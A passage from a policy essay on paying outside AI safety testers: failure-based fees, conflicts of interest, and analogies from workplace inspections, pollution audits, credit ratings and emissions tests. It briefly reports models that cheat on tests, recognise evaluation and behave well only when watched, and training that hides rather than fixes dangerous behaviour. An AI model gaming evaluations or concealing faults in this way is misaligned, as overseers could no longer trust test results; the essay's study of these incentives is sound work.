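Restricting access is the cheapest choice for the developer, but it leaves twice as many failures in the released model. Adding the early test leaves the same number of failures at release as the outside test alone, because the tester would have found those 40 failures anyway. However, the early test gets them fixed sooner, which matters if the developer's staff are already using the model.

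Testers already work with restricted access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, so they soon reach its usage limits and cannot run large or thorough evaluations before release. Saving on fees does not explain all such restrictions, since OpenAI gave METR a narrower task in November than METR had proposed, and METR does not accept payment for its assessments. A fee that rises with the number of failures would give developers one more reason to keep testers' access narrow.

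Developers also pay less for easier tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Information about ten flaws would cost at least as much as the fixed charge in the example. A developer that chose the easier test would pay a lower fixed charge and probably pay for fewer failures too.

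A tester that hopes for repeat business may overlook borderline failures. A model that behaves well only during tests can also lower the failure count without anyone intending it to, which would earn its developer a discount. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are increasingly cheating on tests and learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

Early testing can make this problem worse, depending on how the developer fixes the faults it finds. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that suppressing behaviour that looks dangerous may produce models that are just as dangerous but harder to catch. A developer that trains its model against an early test may remove the signs of a fault without fixing its cause. The outside tester would then find fewer failures, and the developer would pay less for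 testing even though the model was no safer.

One partial remedy is to plant known faults in a model and see how many the tester catches, as software engineers sometimes do with programs. A tester that found only two of ten planted faults would probably have missed many real ones too. But planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arose in training, so a good score would not prove that the test was thorough.

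A fee based on the number of failures also charges the same for minor and dangerous ones. Suppose a model has 40 minor failures that cost $5,000 each to fix and one dangerous failure that costs $500,000 to fix. Fixing the minor ones costs $200,000 and cuts the testing fee by $800,000. Fixing the dangerous one cuts the fee by only $20,000, which gives the developer almost no reason to do it. The tester could charge more for serious failures, but then the tester and the developer would have to agree on how serious each failure is.

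### Three ways to pay a tester

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer rewards the tasks it can measure, the employee neglects the rest. For instance, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may lead them to neglect the pupils' curiosity and creativity. When the unmeasured work matters enough, a flat salary can be better than a bonus.

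AI testers have the same problem, because counting the failures they find is much easier than judging how well they looked for others. The table applies this reasoning to three common kinds of contract.

| Contract | What it encourages the developer to do | What it encourages the tester to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Ask for as much work as the contract allows; the fee gives no reason to fix or hide failures | Finish quickly, and avoid findings that require long reports or retests |
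| Hourly fee | Prepare well and fix failures early, but also limit the scope and cap the hours | Work longer than necessary, whether or not the extra time is useful |
| Payment per failure | Fix failures early, make them harder to find, and dispute what counts | Look for failures that are quick to find, and report one fault as several |

Paying a tester for each failure can discourage it from looking for dangerous failures that are hard to find. Suppose a tester has 100 hours and earns $20,000 per failure. It can earn $1 million by finding 50 minor failures at two hours each. If it instead spends all 100 hours on one difficult search with a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous failure, it earns $10,000 on average. To make the two options equally profitable, the fee for the dangerous failure would have to be $2 million, 100 times the fee for a minor one.

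A fixed fee avoids this distortion but gives the tester no financial reason to work hard, so it works best when the tester has other reasons, such as professional pride, a reputation to protect or fear of the risks.

A developer's bill can depend on failures even if the tester's income does not. For example, the developer could pay extra when a model needs a second test, while the tester's staff earn the same salary whatever they find. The extra charge could still encourage the developer to fix failures early, and the tester would gain nothing by inflating the count. The AI researchers' September letter opposed payment contingent on findings. A fee per failure paid directly to the tester would clearly break that condition, while this arrangement would be easier to reconcile with it.

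None of this removes the developer's incentive to hide failures, since its bill still depends on what the tester finds.

### Fee for Intervention

Since October 2012, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has charged businesses for an inspection only if the inspector finds a "material breach", meaning a breach of the law serious enough that the inspector must formally write to the business and require action. HSE's *What is fee for intervention?* explains that the fee covers the whole original visit and time spent on reports, specialist advice and helping the business put things right. Businesses pay nothing if they comply with the law or if the inspector only gives advice.

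In the earlier formula, F is zero and the first material breach triggers most of the bill. HSE charges £188 an hour, so a 15-hour case costs £2,820. Further breaches add to the bill only if they take more of the inspector's time.

An independent panel reviewed the scheme in June 2014. According to LRB Consulting's *Fee for Intervention*, which reproduces the panel's conclusions, the fee had raised about £10 million net by the end of January 2014. The panel could not say definitively whether the fee had given businesses more reason to comply. It saw "some evidence" of an incentive to manage safety better, but thought the scheme was too new to judge and that inspections played a limited role in raising standards.

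Even that cautious finding rests on limited research. Construction Management reports that the panel did no research of its own and drew on information from HSE, the regulator. The panel was somewhat independent of HSE, as a university professor chaired it and its members included people from a trade union and a small-business group.

A UK government review of HSE, also from 2014, found a side effect of the fee that matters more for AI. Businesses told the reviewer they had become reluctant to seek advice or extend an inspector's visit, in case this led to a fee. Before the fee, inspectors and employers had often worked out together how to control a risk, and some of their solutions had spread to other companies in the industry. The reviewer concluded that the fee was damaging these relationships.

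AI testers also depend on developers to share information. METR, for example, used OpenAI's own incident records to assess GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had been paying for each failure, sharing those records would have raised its bill. A contract could encourage disclosure by exempting failures that the developer reports before the test begins, while still charging for those it missed or withheld.

The British scheme also shows that a time-based fee may not reflect danger. An obvious breach of a well-known rule takes an inspector little time, while a borderline case may need long discussions and a specialist. The government reviewer pointed out that a business with a serious breach could pay less than one that had tried to comply and narrowly failed. The same could happen in AI testing. A model that readily helps with a cyberattack fails within minutes, while a tester might spend weeks deciding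 whether ambiguous behaviour amounts to deception.

Businesses also feared that inspectors would look for minor breaches to raise money. The reviewer received no substantial evidence that inspectors had changed their behaviour, and the independent panel found no sign that the fee had influenced enforcement decisions. One likely reason is that the money goes first to the Treasury, which limits how much it returns to HSE. But HSE still needed the income, because it expected a shortfall of around £20 million a year without the fee.

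The panel supported keeping the fee, but urged HSE not to let the income influence how many inspectors it had or whom they inspected. The UK government reviewer, however, called it "a dangerous model" to link a regulator's funding to its income from what businesses saw as fines. He recommended phasing out the fee unless HSE could break that link or show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

Businesses also objected that HSE ruled on disputes over its own bills. Out-Law News' *HSE publishes plans for 'fully independent' fee for intervention disputes process* reports that HSE agreed to introduce a new disputes system by September 2017 as part of settling a court challenge. An AI tester that charged per failure would need a similar system from the start, because every disagreement about what counts as a failure would affect the developer's bill.

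### Reinspection fees in the United States

American food law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge for a repeat inspection only if the first one found a violation that matters to food safety. The wrong font size on a label does not count. FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Domestic and Foreign Facility Reinspection* (2025) sets the rate for the year to September 2026 at $339 an hour if the inspection requires domestic travel and $376 if it requires foreign travel. The bill includes preparation, travel, laboratory work and reports. An average domestic inspection takes about 45 hours, so a repeat visit of that length would cost roughly $15,300.

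The law limits the FDA's temptation to profit from failures. The FDA must base the fees on its estimated costs and can spend the money only on the activity it charged for.

The FDA's reinspection fee for food companies provides almost no evidence on whether failure-dependent fees encourage companies to prepare better. The FDA says it does not intend to invoice food companies for reinspections until it publishes guidance on how to request a fee reduction, and it took the same position in 2011. Companies have little reason to change their behaviour to avoid a bill they do not expect to receive.

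The FDA charges a similar fee to outsourcing facilities, which compound drugs. Lachman Consultants' *Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026) explains that a facility pays a reinspection fee if an inspection finds problems and the FDA has to return to check compliance. The agency expects only 87 facilities to register in FY 2027. With so few, it would be hard to attribute a change in violations to the fee.

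### Bug bounties

Some AI developers already pay outsiders who report individual failures, through programmes called bug bounties. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* compares programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method of getting a model to reveal detailed harmful information. Google pays up to $20,000 for the most serious faults in its most important products. OpenAI has a general safety programme and a separate one for biological risks, which offers $25,000 for a single method that defeats the model's safeguards on all five test questions.

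The post counts only six rewards from OpenAI's general programme since it began in July 2025. The average reward over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but that too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may define failures narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not explain which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

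The company that pays also decides which faults qualify for a reward. OpenAI announced that a fault must be reproducible at least half the time, although the programme's rules allow some exceptions for less reliable faults with a high impact. A fault that appears in one attempt out of ten can still be dangerous, because an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Google does not reward people for getting a model to produce content that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's general programme has a similar exclusion.

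Bug bounties are better suited to finding faults than to making developers test earlier. They usually begin after release, and a developer that finds them too expensive can narrow or close them. Participants also earn nothing if they find nothing, so few can afford a search that takes months and may fail. A bounty is therefore a poor substitute for a contract that pays a tester to examine one difficult question, such as whether a model deceives its developer.

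### Testing developers with good records less often

A developer might also test earlier to avoid heavier scrutiny of its later models. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used the threat of heavier scrutiny to explain why most companies in the United States seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators inspected them rarely and fined them lightly.

In Harrington's model, the regulator inspects companies with good records rarely and those with bad records often, and moves companies between the two groups according to what it finds. A company with a good record then complies partly to stay out of the group with bad records, so even a small fine can have a large effect.

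Suppose a regulator examines one AI model in five, and early testing costs $400,000 per model. A developer that skips early testing pays an extra $1 million if the regulator examines its model. Skipping costs $200,000 on average, so the developer skips. Now suppose a developer caught skipping must also pay for full examinations of its next four models, at an extra $500,000 each. Getting caught then costs $3 million, so skipping costs $600,000 on average, and early testing becomes the cheaper option.

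Heavier scrutiny has to last long enough to deter the developer from skipping early testing. If it covered only the next model, getting caught would cost $1.5 million, or $300,000 on average after accounting for the chance of getting caught. The developer would then skip early testing while its record was good and take more care only when the regulator was examining every model.

This approach could give large developers a stronger incentive than a small fee, because full examinations take time, which is their scarcest resource. But it also gives developers more reason to hide failures, since concealing one avoids scrutiny of several later models. A good record is also less informative for an AI developer than for a factory that runs the same equipment every year, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessors lacked.

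A developer's openness about its own failures may be a better guide to its next model. If a developer repeatedly records and discloses failures before the tester finds them, the tester has some reason to trust the developer's internal checks. Occasional full examinations would still be needed to check whether that trust was justified.

### Do late fixes cost more?

A developer may save money by fixing failures early even if the tester charges a fixed fee. If each failure costs $10,000 more to fix after the outside test than before it, fixing 40 early saves $400,000, enough to pay for the early test in the original example.

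Many software engineers believe that late fixes are far more expensive than early ones. The software engineer Barry Boehm made the classic case in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He argued that on large projects, correcting a fault after delivery could cost up to 100 times as much as correcting it while the team was still deciding what the software should do. The ratio was much lower on small projects.

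A more recent paper, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) by Tim Menzies and colleagues, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. It found that fixing problems in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing them soon after they arose. All the projects followed a disciplined method called the Team Software Process, so the result may not apply to less disciplined teams. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that Boehm's ratio applies everywhere.

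Neither work covers the kind of AI model that developers now train. For these models, the cost of a late fix probably varies a great deal. A developer can sometimes add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, which may be quick but leaves the fault in the model. Removing the fault may require more training, and then new tests for problems the training caused. Looking for failures early therefore saves a developer little if it expects to use a filter, but much more if it expects to retrain the model.

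### How much time testers get

Outside testers seem to be getting less time to study models before release. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Chan thought that testing periods were short and access was limited because the work is voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said of the companies that grant access.

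A short test makes the developer's early work more valuable, because the outside tester has little time to find what the developer missed. But the tester also finds fewer failures. If the fee rises with the number of failures found, a developer that cut the test from three weeks to three days would probably pay less and release sooner.

Competition helps explain why the time is so short. Bova and colleagues point out that rivals' expected release dates act as informal deadlines. In the model, developers in a competitive market fund new tests well at first, then cut back as the rewards for moving fast grow. The early tests keep working for a while, so the danger looks well understood until AI models outgrow them.

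Bova and colleagues use a mathematical model to show why tests must keep up with the abilities of new AI models. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and calculate how likely testers are to notice when an AI model has passed a chosen danger threshold. The chance of missing it is exp(−S), where S measures how much effective testing covers the range between the threshold and the AI model's true level. Testers have a 37% chance of missing the crossing if S is 1, and a 14% chance if S is 2.

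In an example with numbers that Bova and colleagues chose for illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. A modest set of tests that covers the whole scale evenly misses the crossing of the threshold slightly less than 10% of the time. If the tests become much weaker above level 6, the chance of missing it rises to 40%. Their model assumes that tests never raise false alarms. They conclude that the longer developers and governments wait to build good tests, the more they must spend in a short time for even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

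That supports investing in tests early, but it does not show that a fee that depends on failures would lead developers to do so. Neither this model nor the one by Choi and colleagues, described in the previous section, includes such a fee.

The fee also rewards developers for removing failures by the time of the outside test, when they should remove them before their staff start using the model. Suppose staff use a model for four months before the outside test. If the developer runs its own test in the last week and removes 40 failures, it saves the same $800,000 in fees as if it had removed them at the start, even though staff used the model with those failures for four months.

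METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) listed three risks that a test just before release does little to prevent: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. METR recommended that developers forecast the abilities of future models and, at a minimum, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. After the Hugging Face attack, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, went further and wrote that a capable model with the wrong goals could already cause harm during training or internal tests, Axios reports.

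A contract can deal with this more directly by setting the date of the outside test. If the tester examines a checkpoint before the developer's staff begin using the model widely, the developer has to prepare by then, even if it pays a fixed fee. A second test before release could look for failures that later training introduced.

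## Does payment by the tested company make testers lenient?

Even if a developer agrees to a fixed fee and an early test date, it still chooses its tester and can hire a different one next time. It usually prefers a favorable report, because a bad one can delay a release and alarm customers. A tester that wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient and report a model as safer than the evidence warrants. It can do this without lying, for instance by ending a search early or calling a borderline failure a pass.

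Suppose a tester earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer, and finds a serious failure in that developer's model. If the tester reports the failure, there is a 30% chance that the developer will switch to another tester. If it plays the failure down, there is a 5% chance that it will be exposed and lose its other clients, who pay $6 million. A second tester has the same income and faces the same odds, but has 20 clients that pay equal fees.

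| Average loss | One client pays $4 million | 20 equal clients |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest report | 30% of $4 million = $1.2 million | 30% of $0.5 million = $0.15 million |
| From a lenient report | 5% of $6 million = $0.3 million | 5% of $9.5 million = $0.475 million |

The first tester would earn more by being lenient, but the second would earn more by being honest. If all clients are the same size, a tester needs more than seven of them before honesty earns it more. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so at these odds a tester with equal business from each would still earn more by being lenient.

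For the tester with one large client, honesty would be more profitable than leniency only if the chance of exposure were above 20%. That is a high threshold for a credence good, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after purchase. An unreported flaw that causes harm within weeks may expose the tester, but one that matters only in a rare catastrophe could stay hidden for years.

A developer can also get a lenient report from honest testers by choosing among them. Suppose each of three testers has a 70% chance of spotting a failure, independently of the others. A developer that picks one at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it asks all three for a preliminary opinion and then hires the one whose opinion is most favorable, its chance rises to about 66%.

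### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on leniency comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court scheme had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

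The scheme's formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

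The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers kept 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
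- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of what the law allows.

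| Share of particle readings | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have invented readings that showed plants narrowly obeying the law. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, although the last row of the table shows that it did not end them.

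Pollution also averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few old-system plants, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it by almost half. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of past violations.

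The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was over ten times the limit. More honest reports led plants to clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

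### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows that the four changes together made auditors more honest. It can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central pool, because every plant in the new system received all four changes. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

There are some clues about the effects of the other parts of the new system. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The researchers did not randomise that change, so something else could have caused part of the rise. They also found tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a recent back-check.

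The researchers could rule out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, because some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The honesty of a firm's reports in Gujarat depended on who had hired it and whether anyone would check. This matters for AI because people often defend testers by pointing to their integrity.

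Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. A central pool would do little if plants could still choose a friendly auditor. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, take a side payment from the plant and report whatever the plant wanted. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements.

In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, plants pay a fixed price for these audits, so they still fund them but no longer choose the auditor. J-PAL is a research network whose members include all four researchers who ran the experiment. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because the money in its pool was raised for the study, not collected from plants.

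Checking an AI tester would be harder than checking a pollution auditor. A second engineer can check the auditor's readings by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment. But two skilled, honest testers may find different failures in the same AI model, so a disagreement between them would be much weaker evidence of leniency.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the large American agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

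*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) isolates the effect of who pays by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds could not explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

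The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by around 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern makes a conflict of interest a more likely explanation than, say, a change in S&P's general methods. However, the comparison with Moody's does not show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

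The conflict seems to have done more damage before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave high ratings to complicated securities built from mortgages and other debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of one agency by John Griffin and Dragon Tang. The agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

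In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond rating, where bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

Charging investors instead would not guarantee honest ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they want the risky, high-yield bonds they buy to have good ratings. AI testing could have the same problem if its customers mainly wanted a certificate. For example, a hospital that needs an approved model to satisfy its insurer may not want a strict test.

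### Vehicle emissions tests

Many governments license private garages to test cars' emissions and let drivers choose which garage to use. A driver wants to pass, and the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly harms other people. Developers have a similar incentive when a dangerous model would mainly harm other people.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition. A garage that passes a car may win years of repair work, and state rules on test prices prevent it from attracting customers with a discount.

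Bennett and colleagues found that competition produced significantly more leniency for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate (one common trick is to test a clean car in place of a dirty one). This suggests that competition did not raise pass rates only by encouraging garages to do better repairs, though it might have done that too.

The effect in New York was tiny, however. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, put it at less than 0.1 percentage points for each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, when about 93% of cars already passed. They found a far larger effect in Chile, where one company does all the inspections in about half of local markets. In data on more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, a competitor's arrival raised the pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points.

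Emissions tests accounted for about half of that rise. Their pass rate rose from 90% to around 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution increased by about 20%. Pass rates began rising at least six months before the competitor opened, which suggests that stations were already building a reputation for easy passes. Barahona and colleagues argue that New York already had so many garages that one more made little difference.

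Their results suggest that having more testers could make AI testing worse if developers can choose freely among them. In the earlier example, more rivals would raise the 30% chance that a developer leaves after a bad report. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found the same pattern in bond ratings, which rose after a third agency entered the market. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "rubber stamping" if AI auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine.

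In Lizzeri's analysis, described earlier, competition could instead lead certifiers to disclose more. But the analysis assumed that certifiers never lie about what they disclose. Competition can improve the information that honest certifiers provide while also encouraging dishonest ones to cheat.

Barahona and colleagues found no rise in traffic accidents after a competitor arrived, even though stations also passed more cars on safety. One explanation they suggest is that drivers still learned about faulty brakes and either repaired them or drove more carefully. A developer might likewise prefer a clean public report but welcome a private warning about a failure that would lose it customers, and fix it.

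### Reputation as a safeguard

Testers and rating agencies often reply that leniency would ruin their reputation, and that nobody would pay for their opinion without a good reputation. Cole and Cooley support this defence in *Rating Agencies* with an economic model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay. Some distortion remains because issuers don't have to reveal ratings they dislike. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

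Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found in *Rating the raters* that concern for reputation keeps a rating agency from inflating ratings only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the immediate gain from inflating those products' ratings can outweigh the risk to the agency's other business, and the agency will sometimes be too lax.

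By this reasoning, a specialist that earns all its income from testing advanced AI models is more likely to be lenient, especially if a few developers provide most of that income. A large consulting firm with thousands of other clients looks less likely to be lenient, because a scandal over one AI model could damage the rest of its business.

Arthur Andersen's collapse is a reason to doubt that an auditor's size is enough to prevent leniency. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

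Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The calculation in the earlier example would therefore have strongly favoured honesty. But the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did, and they made many of the decisions. A large testing firm has the same weakness if it judges staff by whether they keep an important client.

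Andersen's collapse is also poor evidence that market pressure alone punishes lenient auditors. When clients were leaving, the firm faced criminal charges, and a conviction would normally have barred it from auditing public companies. Months before Enron failed, Andersen paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of another client, Waste Management, but kept most of its business. The earlier example assumes that an auditor exposed as lenient loses all its other clients, but clients that want a lenient auditor may stay.

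More than half of Enron's payments to Andersen were for work other than auditing, so a strict auditor risked losing that income as well as the audit fees. AI testing already has a similar conflict. NPR reports that Accenture, which Anthropic is paying to test its models, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the potential conflict. Accenture itself began as Andersen's consulting arm and separated before Enron collapsed.

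### Testers who take no fee

A tester that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to examine the next unreleased model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who has worked on the state's AI auditor laws, said in October 2026 that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," Jefferson Public Radio reports. She did not name the evaluators or give an example of a finding that one of them had changed.

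METR has acknowledged a similar pressure. NPR quotes a METR disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies."

Losing access to a developer's models can cost a nonprofit tester as much as losing a client costs a commercial one. Suppose a nonprofit receives $10 million a year from donors and nothing from developers, but its donors would give $4 million less if it could no longer examine one leading developer's models. If an unfavorable report carries a 30% chance of losing that access, it costs the nonprofit $1.2 million on average, the same as for the commercial tester with one large client.

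But some donors would probably give more to a tester that a developer had shut out for telling the truth, and the developer would look as though it had something to hide. A tester that receives both fees and access from a developer can lose both at once, so refusing the fees reduces the pressure to be lenient but doesn't remove it.

Brundage and colleagues argue that dependence on access may lead testers to avoid damaging findings or soften their conclusions, but they do not document a case in which this happened. The paper's many authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although they did not all endorse every claim.

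A developer can also weaken a test before it produces any findings, by limiting the tester's time. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside testing, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four business days. It disclosed all of this under the standard, so readers could take the limits into account. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that OpenAI shortened the test to avoid a bad result, but a shorter test is more likely to miss a model's failures.

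Other testers told NPR about similar conditions. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, said outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings about developers it depends on for access, including criticisms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and of Anthropic's risk report. Neither company cut off METR's access, and both agreed to embedded assessments by METR later in 2026.

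These cases show that a tester can criticize a developer and keep its access, but METR may be unusual. It is the best-known tester, and excluding it after the Hugging Face attack would have embarrassed either company. A developer could stop inviting a small, little-known tester without attracting attention. METR's reports also can't show how a fee would affect a tester, since METR doesn't accept one.

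Published criticism is an unreliable guide to leniency because the public sees only the findings that testers and developers release. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing paid and unpaid testers on the same model, much as Jiang and colleagues compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. The comparison would be fair only if both testers had the same time and access, which the developer controls.

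## Can developers pay without controlling the tester?

A developer that pays for a safety test usually also decides who does the test, how much to pay, whether to continue the contract, and who reads the report first. Someone else can make any of these decisions while the developer still pays.

Each decision gives the developer a different kind of influence. If it chooses the tester, it can pick a lenient one. If it sets the fee, it can pay too little for a thorough test, as many polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there changed the rules. If it can end the contract, it can punish a bad report. If it sees the report first, it can press for changes before anyone else knows of a problem. But it can also use an early look legitimately, to correct factual errors and fix security holes before attackers read about them.

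The table shows who usually makes these decisions, or who would make them under the main proposals.

| Design | Who chooses the tester? | Who sets the fee? | Who can end the contract? | Who sees the report first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Developer | Developer and tester | Either, unless the contract forbids it | Developer |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Fund | Fund | Developer and an oversight body |
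| Fee to a government agency | Agency, which may use its own staff | Law or agency | Agency | Agency |
| Payment by an insurer | Insurer | Insurer and tester | Insurer | Insurer |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and the developer chooses whom to admit | Donors | Donors can stop the money, and the developer can stop access | Usually the developer, to check for secrets |

A levy is a contribution that each developer pays according to a formula, such as a share of spending on AI. It does not determine who does the testing, so the money can go to either a pooled fund or a government agency.

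### Direct contracts with safeguards

Under a direct contract, the developer chooses the tester, but the two can agree to limit the developer's power. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has written a standard for such agreements called AEF-1, whose first version dates from December 2025.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1 and has adopted it, explains how it applies the standard:

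- **Payment.** SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does others without payment. It never accepts money that depends on the results, and every public report states whether anyone paid.
- **Access.** It asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer plans to release. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone defeated those protections. If the access was too limited to support a judgement, the report says so.
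- **Publication.** SecureBio controls the analysis and the wording. The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

AEF-1 also covers testers' own investments. People should not take part in testing a developer if they or a close relative hold shares in it, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. This rule matters because many people with the right skills have worked for a developer and received shares as part of their pay.

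Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, so the standard is already useful to readers. But it binds only the testers that adopt it. OpenAI gave SecureBio four business days to test Astra. SecureBio disclosed the short deadline because of AEF-1, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time.

A tester can also control every word of a report but need the developer's permission to publish it, as SecureBio does at Anthropic's lowest level of access. SecureBio says it publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate, but under the terms, it cannot publish its current review at Anthropic without the company's approval.

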